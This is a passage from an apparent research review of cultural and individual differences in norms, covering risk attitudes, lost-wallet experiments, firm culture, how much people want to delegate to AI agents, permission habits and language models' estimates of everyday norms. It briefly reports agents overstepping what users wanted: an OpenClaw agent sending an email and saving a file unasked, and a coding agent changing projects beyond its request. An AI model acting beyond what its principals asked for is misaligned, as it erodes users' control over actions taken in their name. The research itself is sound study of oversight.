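In the second, respondents rated their general willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. The final score gives the two measures roughly equal weight. The researchers chose both questions and their weights by testing which answers best predicted people's behavior in experiments.

Falk and his co-authors then found that only 9.0% of the variation in scores lay between countries, and the rest lay between people in the same country. For the survey's other five measures, which include patience and trust, the share between countries ranged from 7.0% to 13.5%.

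Sub-Saharan Africans scored 0.34 standard deviations above the world average for willingness to take risks, and Eastern Europeans scored 0.12 below it, but this gap is small next to the spread within each region. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from sub-Saharan Africa would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen Eastern European about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the regions did not differ. Women were more averse to risk than men in almost every country, but by only 0.17 standard deviations on average, so knowing a person's gender would not help an agent much either in predicting their attitude to risk.

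Measurement error could make the differences between individuals look larger than they are, because careless answers add to the variation within a country but largely cancel out in its average. Falk and his co-authors considered a very pessimistic case, in which a person's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.33. Differences between countries would then account for 27% of the variation, about three times the uncorrected share. With the correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 that researchers typically find for such questions, they would account for 15–18%, so in both cases most of the variation would still be between people in the same country.

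Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance are not a good substitute for the survey's risk-taking scores. Countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance tend to score low on risk-taking, but the correlation is only −0.38.

The survey asked people about hypothetical gambles with their own money. An agent more often takes risks with an employer's money, a principal's reputation or files that nobody has backed up. People who gamble with their own savings may be careful with their company's money, so even a principal's survey score may not predict what she would let an agent do.

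### Property

An agent that handles files, bookings and accounts often comes across things that belong to someone other than its principal. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment on how people treat a stranger's belongings. The researchers handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries.

Research assistants handed in wallets at the counters of banks, theaters, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and other public offices. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet around the corner and were in a hurry, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see the contents without opening them. Each held a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held money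 worth $13.45, adjusted for local purchasing power. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. The pooled rates in those three countries were 46% without money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Only 29% of 279 leading economists and 18% of a group of non-experts predicted that the American rate would rise with the sum. On average, the economists expected a slightly lower rate for the large sum, and the non-experts expected a much lower one.

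The researchers found no sign that employees feared punishment, since neither security cameras nor witnesses explained the effect. Employees were not pocketing the cash either, because more than 98% of the money came back in the wallets the team checked. The researchers' explanation is that people care about the owner and dislike seeing themselves as thieves. Employees reported a wallet with a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, 9.2 percentage points more often than one without. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

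The money effect thus went in the same direction in nearly every country, but average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%. BBC Science Focus' *These are the most dishonest countries in the world, according to science* lists the highest rates in Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands, and the lowest in Peru, Morocco and China.

The Chinese result shows how easily a measure of honesty can pick up other things, such as how often people use email. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized studies in China* that ordinary Chinese citizens seldom use it. They handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing with a code that opened a page in WeChat, the dominant messaging app. Finders reported 59.3% of them, whereas Cohn and his co-authors had received emails about only 7% of their wallets without money in China. Hung and her co-authors warn against comparing the two rates directly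 because the designs differed in several ways. They also found that Chinese participants worried that a lost wallet might be a scam, and that a message assuring them it was safe made them less willing to report it.

A second Chinese team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities and also measured how many wallets it could recover, in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*. According to the news portal NetEase, in *中国人诚信度排名垫底* ("Chinese people rank last in honesty"), only 27.4% of the owners got an email, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Many employees had apparently kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner to come back.

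Yang and his co-authors linked this safekeeping to collectivism, but Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, replied that the link disappears when an error in the statistical analysis is corrected. So the evidence supports a difference in what people do with lost property, but not this explanation for it. Email habits alone do not explain the national differences, however. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues found in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital* that reporting rates were strongly correlated with survey measures of how much people trust others in general.

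Local norms may affect whether an agent handling lost property is expected to contact the owner or keep the item safe. Suppose an office manager writes, "Someone left a bag in the meeting room, please take care of it." In Zurich she might expect the agent to email the owner named on the luggage tag. In Shanghai she might expect it to have reception keep the bag, and the owner could mistake an unexpected message from an unknown address for a scam.

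Studies of children give some evidence of when people think a thing has changed hands, which lost-wallet studies don't measure. *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* reviews this research. In one study, Kanngiesser and colleagues showed four-year-olds in China, Japan and Britain a video in which one character picked up a blank sheet of paper and then a second character held it. Children in all three countries said the paper belonged to the first character. When the second character drew a picture on it, most British children said it belonged to the second character, while Chinese and Japanese children favored neither.

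An agent faces a similar puzzle with adults when it is told to improve a colleague's draft, because the colleague may or may not still consider the draft hers after heavy rewriting. Findings about four-year-olds are weak evidence about office workers, and *Who Is the Rightful Owner* notes that most research on children's ownership judgments comes from Western countries. Whichever view the colleague takes, the safest course is to edit a copy.

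### Country or person

The four matters are easier to compare by the share of variation that lies between countries. For risk, that share is 9% in the Global Preference Survey. In a rough calculation from YouGov's percentages, with the eight countries weighted equally, nationality accounts for about 16% of the variation in whether a diner normally tips waiters. If the 40 national rates in the wallet study were spread evenly between 14% and 76%, nationality would account for about 13% of the variation in whether an employee wrote to the owner.

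By this measure, most of the variation in all three lies within countries. But this share is a poor guide to what an agent should assume, because the agent must choose one action. Most Germans normally tip waiters and most Danes do not, so learning the country reverses the best guess. It also does so for taarof, where native speakers usually gave the expected reply and outsiders usually did not, and for reporting a found wallet by email, though an agent in China could draw the wrong conclusion from the email result. For risk, learning the country changes the best guess only slightly, and the agent would learn more by asking the principal one question or looking at her past bookings.

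Part of the apparent national difference in the wallet figures may also be a difference between employers, because the people at the counters were at work and some of their employers presumably had rules for lost property.

None of these studies measures norms about how hard to bargain, what a firm may give a client, or when someone may use a colleague's things without asking. An agent could do its principal the most damage in these cases, and findings about tipping and lost wallets are not a sound basis for guessing the norms.

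## Differences between workplaces and between individuals

Most of the variation in risk-taking lies between people in the same country, so an agent that knows which country its principal lives in still has a lot to learn about the principal and their employer, whose unwritten rules may differ from those of a neighboring firm. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much freedom people give AI agents. People differ widely about most kinds of action, but a small study suggests that nearly everyone wants to see an email before an agent sends it.

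### How a firm builds unwritten rules

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps explained why firms depend on rules that nobody writes down. No contract can list every situation that will come up at work, so employees accept that their superiors will decide many things later. A superior could use this power against them, but the firm's need to keep its reputation protects them.

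Suppose that each time employees trust a firm with a decision, the firm gains 10 by deciding fairly or 15 by taking advantage of them, and that they never trust it again once it has taken advantage. If p is the probability that another decision will follow, deciding fairly every time is worth 10 + 10p + 10p² + ..., or 10/(1 − p). This is more than 15 when p is above one third, so a firm that expects to stay in business does better by being fair.

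The calculation assumes that employees can tell when the firm has taken advantage of them. In a situation nobody foresaw, they have no promise to check the decision against. Kreps's solution is a principle simple and broad enough for people to recognize in new cases, for example that a customer never pays for the firm's mistakes. In his account, a firm's culture consists largely of such a principle and how the firm teaches it.

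A firm will sometimes keep to its principle even when an exception would bring a better result, because each exception makes the principle harder to recognize. Suppose the consultancy in the thank-you gift example never sends any client more than a card. A box of chocolates would do no harm to a client in private business, and an agent that considered only that client might order one. But staff can follow a flat rule without checking each client's position, and officials can see that the firm has no favorites.

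### What happened when laboratory firms merged

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer created small firms in a laboratory. Each firm was two participants, a manager and an employee, who had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In every round the manager received eight of the pictures in a certain order and described them so that the employee could pick them out as fast as possible. The pictures had many details in common, so the first descriptions were long. One pair first described a picture by its three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Over 20 rounds, the time that pairs needed fell from several minutes to less than one.

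Weber and Camerer then merged the firms. A manager now directed both her own employee and one from another pair, who had learned a different shorthand for the same pictures. Performance dropped. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the drop on the people from the other firm rather than on the two firms' different habits.

An agent that joins a company is in much the same position as the employee from the other pair. If a manager writes "do the usual for Acme", a colleague knows this means a discount and a phone call, but the agent does not. The result about blame suggests that the manager may decide the agent is incompetent when she could have solved the problem by explaining the phrase. But Weber and Camerer studied people, and managers may judge software differently.

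The experiment also tested only one kind of unwritten rule. A nickname for a picture is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, whereas employees may be tempted to exceed a limit on spending the firm's money. Merging two firms with different spending habits could therefore cause more trouble than occurred in the experiment, or less if the firms write their limits down when they merge.

### A shared standard for workplace email

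Some unwritten rules concern who should hear what, and how. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall described managers who discover a serious problem but do not report it directly to their boss, because the report could make the boss look negligent. They let the information spread among their peers until the right people know, without anyone being on record as having raised it. An agent that found the same problem and sent the boss a clear, polite memo would break this rule without knowing it.

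*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle such situations. In its game, the player works in human resources at a fictional company and has to solve five problems by email. In one, a valued new engineer asks for a private office, which company policy reserves for managers, and the player must refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email had achieved its goal.

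People passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for the model Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. These rates measure success with GPT-4o, and a human recipient might have judged differently. The models' emails were almost uniformly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied more and were sometimes curt and casual.

Nguyen and colleagues then had other models judge the emails. Pairs of larger, more capable models agreed more about which emails passed, but even the most capable pairs reached only about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

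Tact explained much of the disagreement between weaker and stronger judges. The researchers defined it as getting the message across without saying too much or creating later problems. In the office case, the player knows the engineer's new salary is $200,000, up from $150,000 at his previous company. Weaker models preferred emails that mentioned the raise as a reason to stop asking, and stronger models marked those emails down. Nguyen and colleagues side with the stronger models and call the argument passive-aggressive. The same pattern appeared in three of the five scenarios. Politeness separated the two groups less well, so the difference is not simply that weaker models tolerate rudeness.

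All five of the study's scenarios take place in one company, so it does not measure the effect on firms with other habits. It does include readers with different standards, and a tactful email can fail with them. In the office case, GPT-4o favored emails that scored between 3.17 and 3.83 on a seven-point scale of tact. Emails by Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 4.28 and those by Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.79, which was too tactful for GPT-4o. Staff at a company where people expect a plain "no, because of the policy" could react similarly, and might search a considerate message for a hidden meaning.

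Widespread use of models could also push firms toward the common standard. When Nguyen and colleagues had models rewrite people's emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic, and those furthest from that style changed the most. If models also screen incoming mail, blunt writers will have another reason to change. A firm could lose its habit of plain speaking without anyone deciding that it should, and switching to another company's model might not help if the leading models favor the same style.

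A firm can counteract this by giving the model examples of its employees' writing. Qwen 3 could not write a curt, casual email from instructions alone. It came closer when the prompt included such emails written by people, but it still had difficulty imitating them. An agent without examples from its principal's workplace should therefore treat its own sense of a good email as one house style among many.

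### How much people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults on how much of various tasks they would want an AI agent to do. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

| Area | Average answer | Wanted the AI to do none of it | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
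|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | not reported | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

In personal finance, about as many answers rejected any automation as asked for complete automation, so an agent that followed the average and did half of the work would disappoint both groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and percentages shows that the area of life accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between tasks in the same area, and chance.

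In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted more automation if they trusted the AI agent with the task, had already used AI for it, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead. They wanted less if they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling. Income, political orientation and general attitude to AI had no reliable effect once the researchers accounted for these factors. The analysis compared people with equal trust, so a general liking for AI may still matter by making people trust an agent with a particular task. But an agent usually has no information about a stranger's income or her trust in it, and the survey gives little reason to infer her trust from her income.

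Participants who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should do the task. About a quarter of the usable answers asked for both independent work and collaboration. One participant wanted the AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many of the other participants probably did not think to mention it, so the low figure does not show that agents can usually act without approval. A study in which people watched an agent act supports this explanation.

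The survey is also a limited guide to what people will accept, because the scenarios were hypothetical, all participants had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude to it.

### What people want when an agent acts

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. None of the students had used it before. Each student did five tasks on a study computer with invented documents and rated the agent on five-point scales after each task.

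| Task | Trust in the agent | Wish to approve before it acts | Spread of answers on approval (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.27 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

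The students agreed most about the email. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. For the other tasks, their average wish for approval was near the middle of the scale, and their answers varied more. Some students wanted no interruption while the agent searched for the deadline, but several worried that it had read financial documents unrelated to their question.

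Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but it bothered them that the agent had sent it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which a person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written and still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. An instruction to "send" may therefore mean "prepare this and show me", even when the person who typed it would not have said so beforehand.

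Stakes alone do not explain the difference, since students wanted the least approval for the assignment check, which the researchers had rated as the task with the most at stake. The agent only identified the right file there, and students could check its answer before submitting anything. The email, by contrast, went straight to another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues point out that the two tasks differed in other ways, so they cannot say which feature mattered most. A thank-you gift, like the email, goes to a third party and is hard to take back, so its sender may well want to see the order first.

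Smaller actions can also surprise people. While planning the schedule, OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students remarked on this. They might not have minded if the agent had told them.

These results seem to conflict with the delegation survey, where communication was the area in which the most people wanted an AI to do everything. But the survey measured how much of a task people wanted the AI to do, and someone could want it to write and send an entire email but still expect to read it first. It also covered only five communication tasks, and its participants had not just watched an agent write to someone in their name. The students' study is better evidence of how people feel when that happens, but it covers 20 people at one university, and people who send a hundred routine messages a day might not want to check each one.

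### How people respond to permission requests

Many agents ask before they act, so people's answers are another way to learn what they want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission.

The survey found different habits within one profession. About 48% of participants said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default, while 22% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to decide each time. About 40% let an agent run with little monitoring. Participants could choose several answers, and many people use more than one approach.

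The programmers agreed more about particular permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files without changing them. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (62%) or to email and other personal information (59%). They were divided on deletion, which 69% were less likely to allow but only 23% ruled out. One interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups to recover from mistakes, so a request to delete a file may seem harmless to a programmer who has a backup and alarming to one who doesn't.

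The same person may also respond differently from one day to the next. About 31% of survey respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee said he read nothing when he had to deliver in three hours, and others paid less attention once the requests became familiar. A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people seldom notice this change in themselves.

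Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as proof of a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. An agent that stopped asking after 50 approvals might be relying on answers the principal gave out of boredom. Approval for one task is also weak evidence of the limits of the next. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not requested.

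Unlike these self-reports, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

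The two changes are consistent. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and has to stop it if it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, and even experienced users left more than nine turns in ten alone. But judging by the figures, people who give an agent more freedom still seem to be watching it.

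The data cannot establish that experience teaches people to trust agents. People who disliked the product or found it risky probably stopped using it, so those who reached 750 sessions were likely more comfortable with agents from the start. They may also do different work or use safer environments. Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may come from users changing the settings to match the independence they prefer, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who stop using the product.

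An agent that serves a stranger should not assume that an experienced user wants full automatic approval or that a new user is cautious. Experienced users did not use full automatic approval in more than half of their sessions, and new users used it in about one session in five.

### Rules that users write themselves

If people differ, they could state their limits in advance so that the agent does not have to guess. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 scripted actions over a day that included email, an airport trip and some work afterwards. Eleven actions served the goals Yan had set for the day. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

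Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the goals, after a model had allowed the other eight.
- 35 people first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then decided only on the actions that their rules had left open.

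The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those whom the model assisted. The difference from the people who approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-assisted group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules did not settle whether the agent could act. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". "Ask" is a reasonable choice for spending, because "never" would have stopped the agent from paying for the airport ride that the goals required. But "ask" was also the most common choice for private information, where every action in the script went beyond the goals, though the participants did not know that when they wrote their rules.

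When the agent then asked, the rule-writers usually agreed. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions put to them.

| Unrequested action | Approved, people who decided on every action | Approved, model-assisted people | Approved, people who wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
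| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column overstates how lax the rule-writers were. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see requests in it, so the column leaves out the people most opposed to those actions. But this doesn't explain the overall result. The rule-writers let through 60% of all the unrequested actions even when we count those their "never" rules stopped, and only 15 of the 148 that went through had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

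It is harder to say whether the approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the goals did not call for it, but Yan had set those goals, the money was imaginary, and a participant might sincerely have welcomed a call to confirm the flight. The answers participants gave beforehand are stronger evidence of a mismatch. In 56 cases, the agent asked rule-writers about an action they had earlier said it should never take, and they approved it in 24. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a person's rules are protecting her.

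The table also shows how much people differ when they see the same request. Among those who decided on every action, about a third would let the agent read private messages or buy insurance. An agent that guessed either way for a stranger would often be wrong. Asking avoids the guess, but people who pay little attention to the question give less reliable answers. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on the harm a wrong guess could do.

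### Permissions for everyone or for each user

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish between permissions that a company sets for a whole product and permissions that vary by user. Suppose a product sends passport details only to the websites of recognized airlines. This rule would be too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel agency and too loose for one who never wants to share her passport details, and no other single rule would suit both.

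Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for user-level permissions and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Six of the proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the request or other context instead. Prediction saves the user effort, but the agent then has to guess the limits of someone it may not know. No proposal fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that did not depend on a model's judgment.

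The commercial agents tended toward one of two extremes. Some frequently asked the user to approve actions, which gives her control but can cause the fatigue that the software practitioners described. Others had a model review actions, which spares the user these requests but gives her little insight into what the model will allow. Unlike most of the research proposals, the commercial agents let users change their permissions later, which matters for people who, like the practitioners, are more careful in some settings than in others.

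A firm may need to set its own rules, at a level between the product and the user. One of the practitioners said his team blocks certain folders and commands before the agent starts work, and Yan notes that Claude Code lets organizations manage permission rules centrally. Such rules let a firm write down some of the limits employees learn from colleagues. They work best for limits a program can check, such as a list of folders or a maximum price, and much less well for a principle like Kreps's, which has to cover cases nobody has listed.

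The studies of individuals suggest that a product can fix some settings for everyone but should leave others open. Showing a preview before the agent writes to someone outside the conversation is a reasonable default for all users, because the students strongly agreed about it and a preview adds little work. People who send many routine messages could turn it off. People disagreed about reading private messages, adding a small purchase and deleting an old file, so any product-wide rule on these will be wrong for many users.

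## What language models know about differences in norms

Where people disagree about a norm, a product can't use one setting for everyone, so an agent has to estimate what whoever it serves would accept. Language models estimate the average American's judgment of everyday behavior better than nearly any single American does. They are much less reliable at estimating how such judgments differ between countries, and they often fail to apply a norm even when the prompt states it.

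### Estimating American norms

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested four models on 555 scenarios. Each scenario pairs one of 37 behaviors, such as belching or working on a laptop, with one of 15 situations, such as a church, an elevator or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9 for how appropriate the behavior was, which gave several dozen ratings per scenario.

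The researchers asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating, then took the mean of its answers. They compared the model's average distance from the American mean with each participant's.

| Model | Average error on the 0–9 scale | Participants with a larger error | The same, after rounding the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
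| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers. Even so, only two of the 555 participants came closer to the average than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, and newer models have replaced the other three.

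The comparison also favors the models because they predicted the average, while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who minds whistling more than most people do may know that others don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a person who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the difference by asking 320 people to estimate the American average. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even when estimating an average, as if a behavior had to be either right or wrong.

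The models made similar mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative, although it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four rated kissing at the movies too high. Three of them rated reading in church, which Americans rate at 6.4, far too low, probably because people associate it with hymns and scripture and the models did not.

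The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates brought little improvement, while averaging several people's estimates helped a great deal because people make different mistakes. Combining people with models worked best. If an agent asks a second model to check its guess about a norm, it should give agreement little weight, because both models may be making the same mistake.

### Two ways to get other countries wrong

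A model could do well on American norms and still know little about how norms differ in other countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using the 90 societies and 150 scenarios of the Global Study. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and a scenario, and asked each model to estimate the average rating that people there would give on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

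The researchers measured two kinds of error separately. Compression is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation in the survey. A value below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. Cross-cultural correlation measures how well the estimates for one scenario track which societies accept the behavior more. It is 1 if the pattern is perfect and 0 if the estimates are unrelated to the survey.

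Suppose that people in three invented societies rate singing in a park. The table gives the survey averages and three possible sets of estimates.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Estimates too close together | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Estimates that misplace societies | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
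| Estimates with both faults | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

An agent whose estimates are too close together correctly ranks Society A as stricter than Society C but underestimates how much people in A object. An agent that misplaces societies would avoid singing in B, where people don't mind it, and treat it as acceptable in A, where they do. An agent with both faults would rate singing as barely acceptable in A and disapprove of it in B. In every row the three numbers average zero, so a test of only the worldwide average would find no error.

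### Results for 90 societies

The real models resemble the bottom row of the invented table.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Average error on the −2.5 to 2.5 scale | Respondents with a larger error, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 58% |

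All four models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. The researchers first saw this with GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction for the other three models and confirmed it. The cross-cultural correlations are averages over the 150 scenarios, and 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model, had a correlation below 0.30.

Some of the discrepancy comes from noise in the survey, whose averages are based on a few dozen ratings each. Noise makes societies look more different than they are and weakens correlations. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, compression rose only to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

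The models did much better at ranking the 150 scenarios within one society, where their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. But the Global Study found that societies rank the scenarios in much the same order, so a model that applied a single ranking everywhere would also do well on this measure. This also helps reconcile the new results with the American ones, since an estimate for one country can be accurate mainly because the model knows what people almost everywhere think of, for example, shouting in a library.

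The models' advantage over individuals varies widely between societies (last column of the table). GPT-5 came closer to the average than 55% of respondents did in a typical society, but the figure ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. In the American study it came closer than 99% of respondents, though the two studies used different scenarios and scales.

Within a society, the models rated acceptable and unacceptable behavior 1.3 to 1.6 times as far apart as respondents did, so they were not simply cautious about giving extreme numbers. They also rated behavior as 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable overall. An agent that relied on these estimates would generally be too strict and would adjust too little to the country.

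Eriksson and colleagues conclude that none of the four models was a reliable source on how everyday norms differ between societies. The makers of all four have since released newer models, which may do better. But GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5 on either measure, so improvement is not guaranteed.

### Where the estimates are better and worse

The models tracked cultural differences fairly well for a few behaviors. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did well and poorly on largely the same behaviors.

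The models were more accurate about a behavior when a larger share of respondents said the problem with it was vulgarity. The researchers first found this pattern in GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other models. It held after they allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. The pattern may exist because people write openly about how cultures differ over sex and indecency, so the training data contain more about those differences than about differences over phone calls. The researchers treat this explanation as provisional because they studied only 15 behaviors.

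This knowledge is poorly matched to the work of an agent that places orders and writes emails. Such an agent seldom needs to know where people may kiss. Bargaining is closer to its work, but GPT-5's correlation there was only 0.12.

The models' estimates also seemed better for richer countries. Across 85 societies, their errors fell as the United Nations' Human Development Index rose, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. The researchers had first removed each society's overall difference in strictness, so models rating some countries too harshly across the board cannot explain the result.

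Most of this gradient disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how unusual a society's norms are and how far apart its ratings of different scenarios lie. More developed societies tend to have less unusual norms, and their ratings tend to lie further apart. Since the models exaggerate the distance between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, their estimates probably fit such societies better whether or not the models know more about them. After the adjustment, development still had a small, reliable effect for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the other two models.

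The adjustment is not conclusive, because development and the distance between ratings are too closely correlated (0.71) for the analysis to separate them cleanly. Another of the study's measures is how fully a model reproduces what sets a society apart from the others, where 1 would be all of it. The four models scored between 0.18 and 0.29 for the West and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asia, which supports the view that models have no special knowledge of Western norms. Whatever the cause, the estimates are less accurate for a principal in a poorer country.

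The models were even worse at estimating how norms have changed. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings for 2003 as well as the present, and compared the estimated change with the change between the two surveys. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 65%. Always guessing that people had become more tolerant would have been right for 56%.

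### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

A model may give poor estimates because it has little information about a society, because the prompt does not draw out what it has, or because it has roughly the right idea but is bad at turning it into a number. Eriksson and colleagues say their results cannot separate these explanations.

If a language model doesn't know a norm, the agent has to learn it from somewhere else, such as a survey, a local colleague or the principal. If the model already has the knowledge, a better prompt or further training might be enough to get the agent to use it.

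Besides the prompt that named no society, the researchers tried several others. They asked directly how appropriate the behavior was, without mentioning imaginary respondents, and they replaced the survey's scale with one from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.40 and 0.55 in these versions. They also asked GPT-5 about university students, who dominate the survey's samples. In the 54 societies with enough student respondents, the correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The weak results are therefore unlikely to come from models describing whole nations while the survey mostly describes students.

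Changing the language helped more. When the researchers used the translations that respondents had read, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' compression scores moved 22% to 69% closer to a perfect 1. This suggests that English prompts leave some of the models' knowledge unused. Gohari Sadr and her co-authors had found much larger gains when they tested taarof in Persian, but they asked models to reply to someone rather than give a number, which may draw more on what the models learned from Persian conversation.

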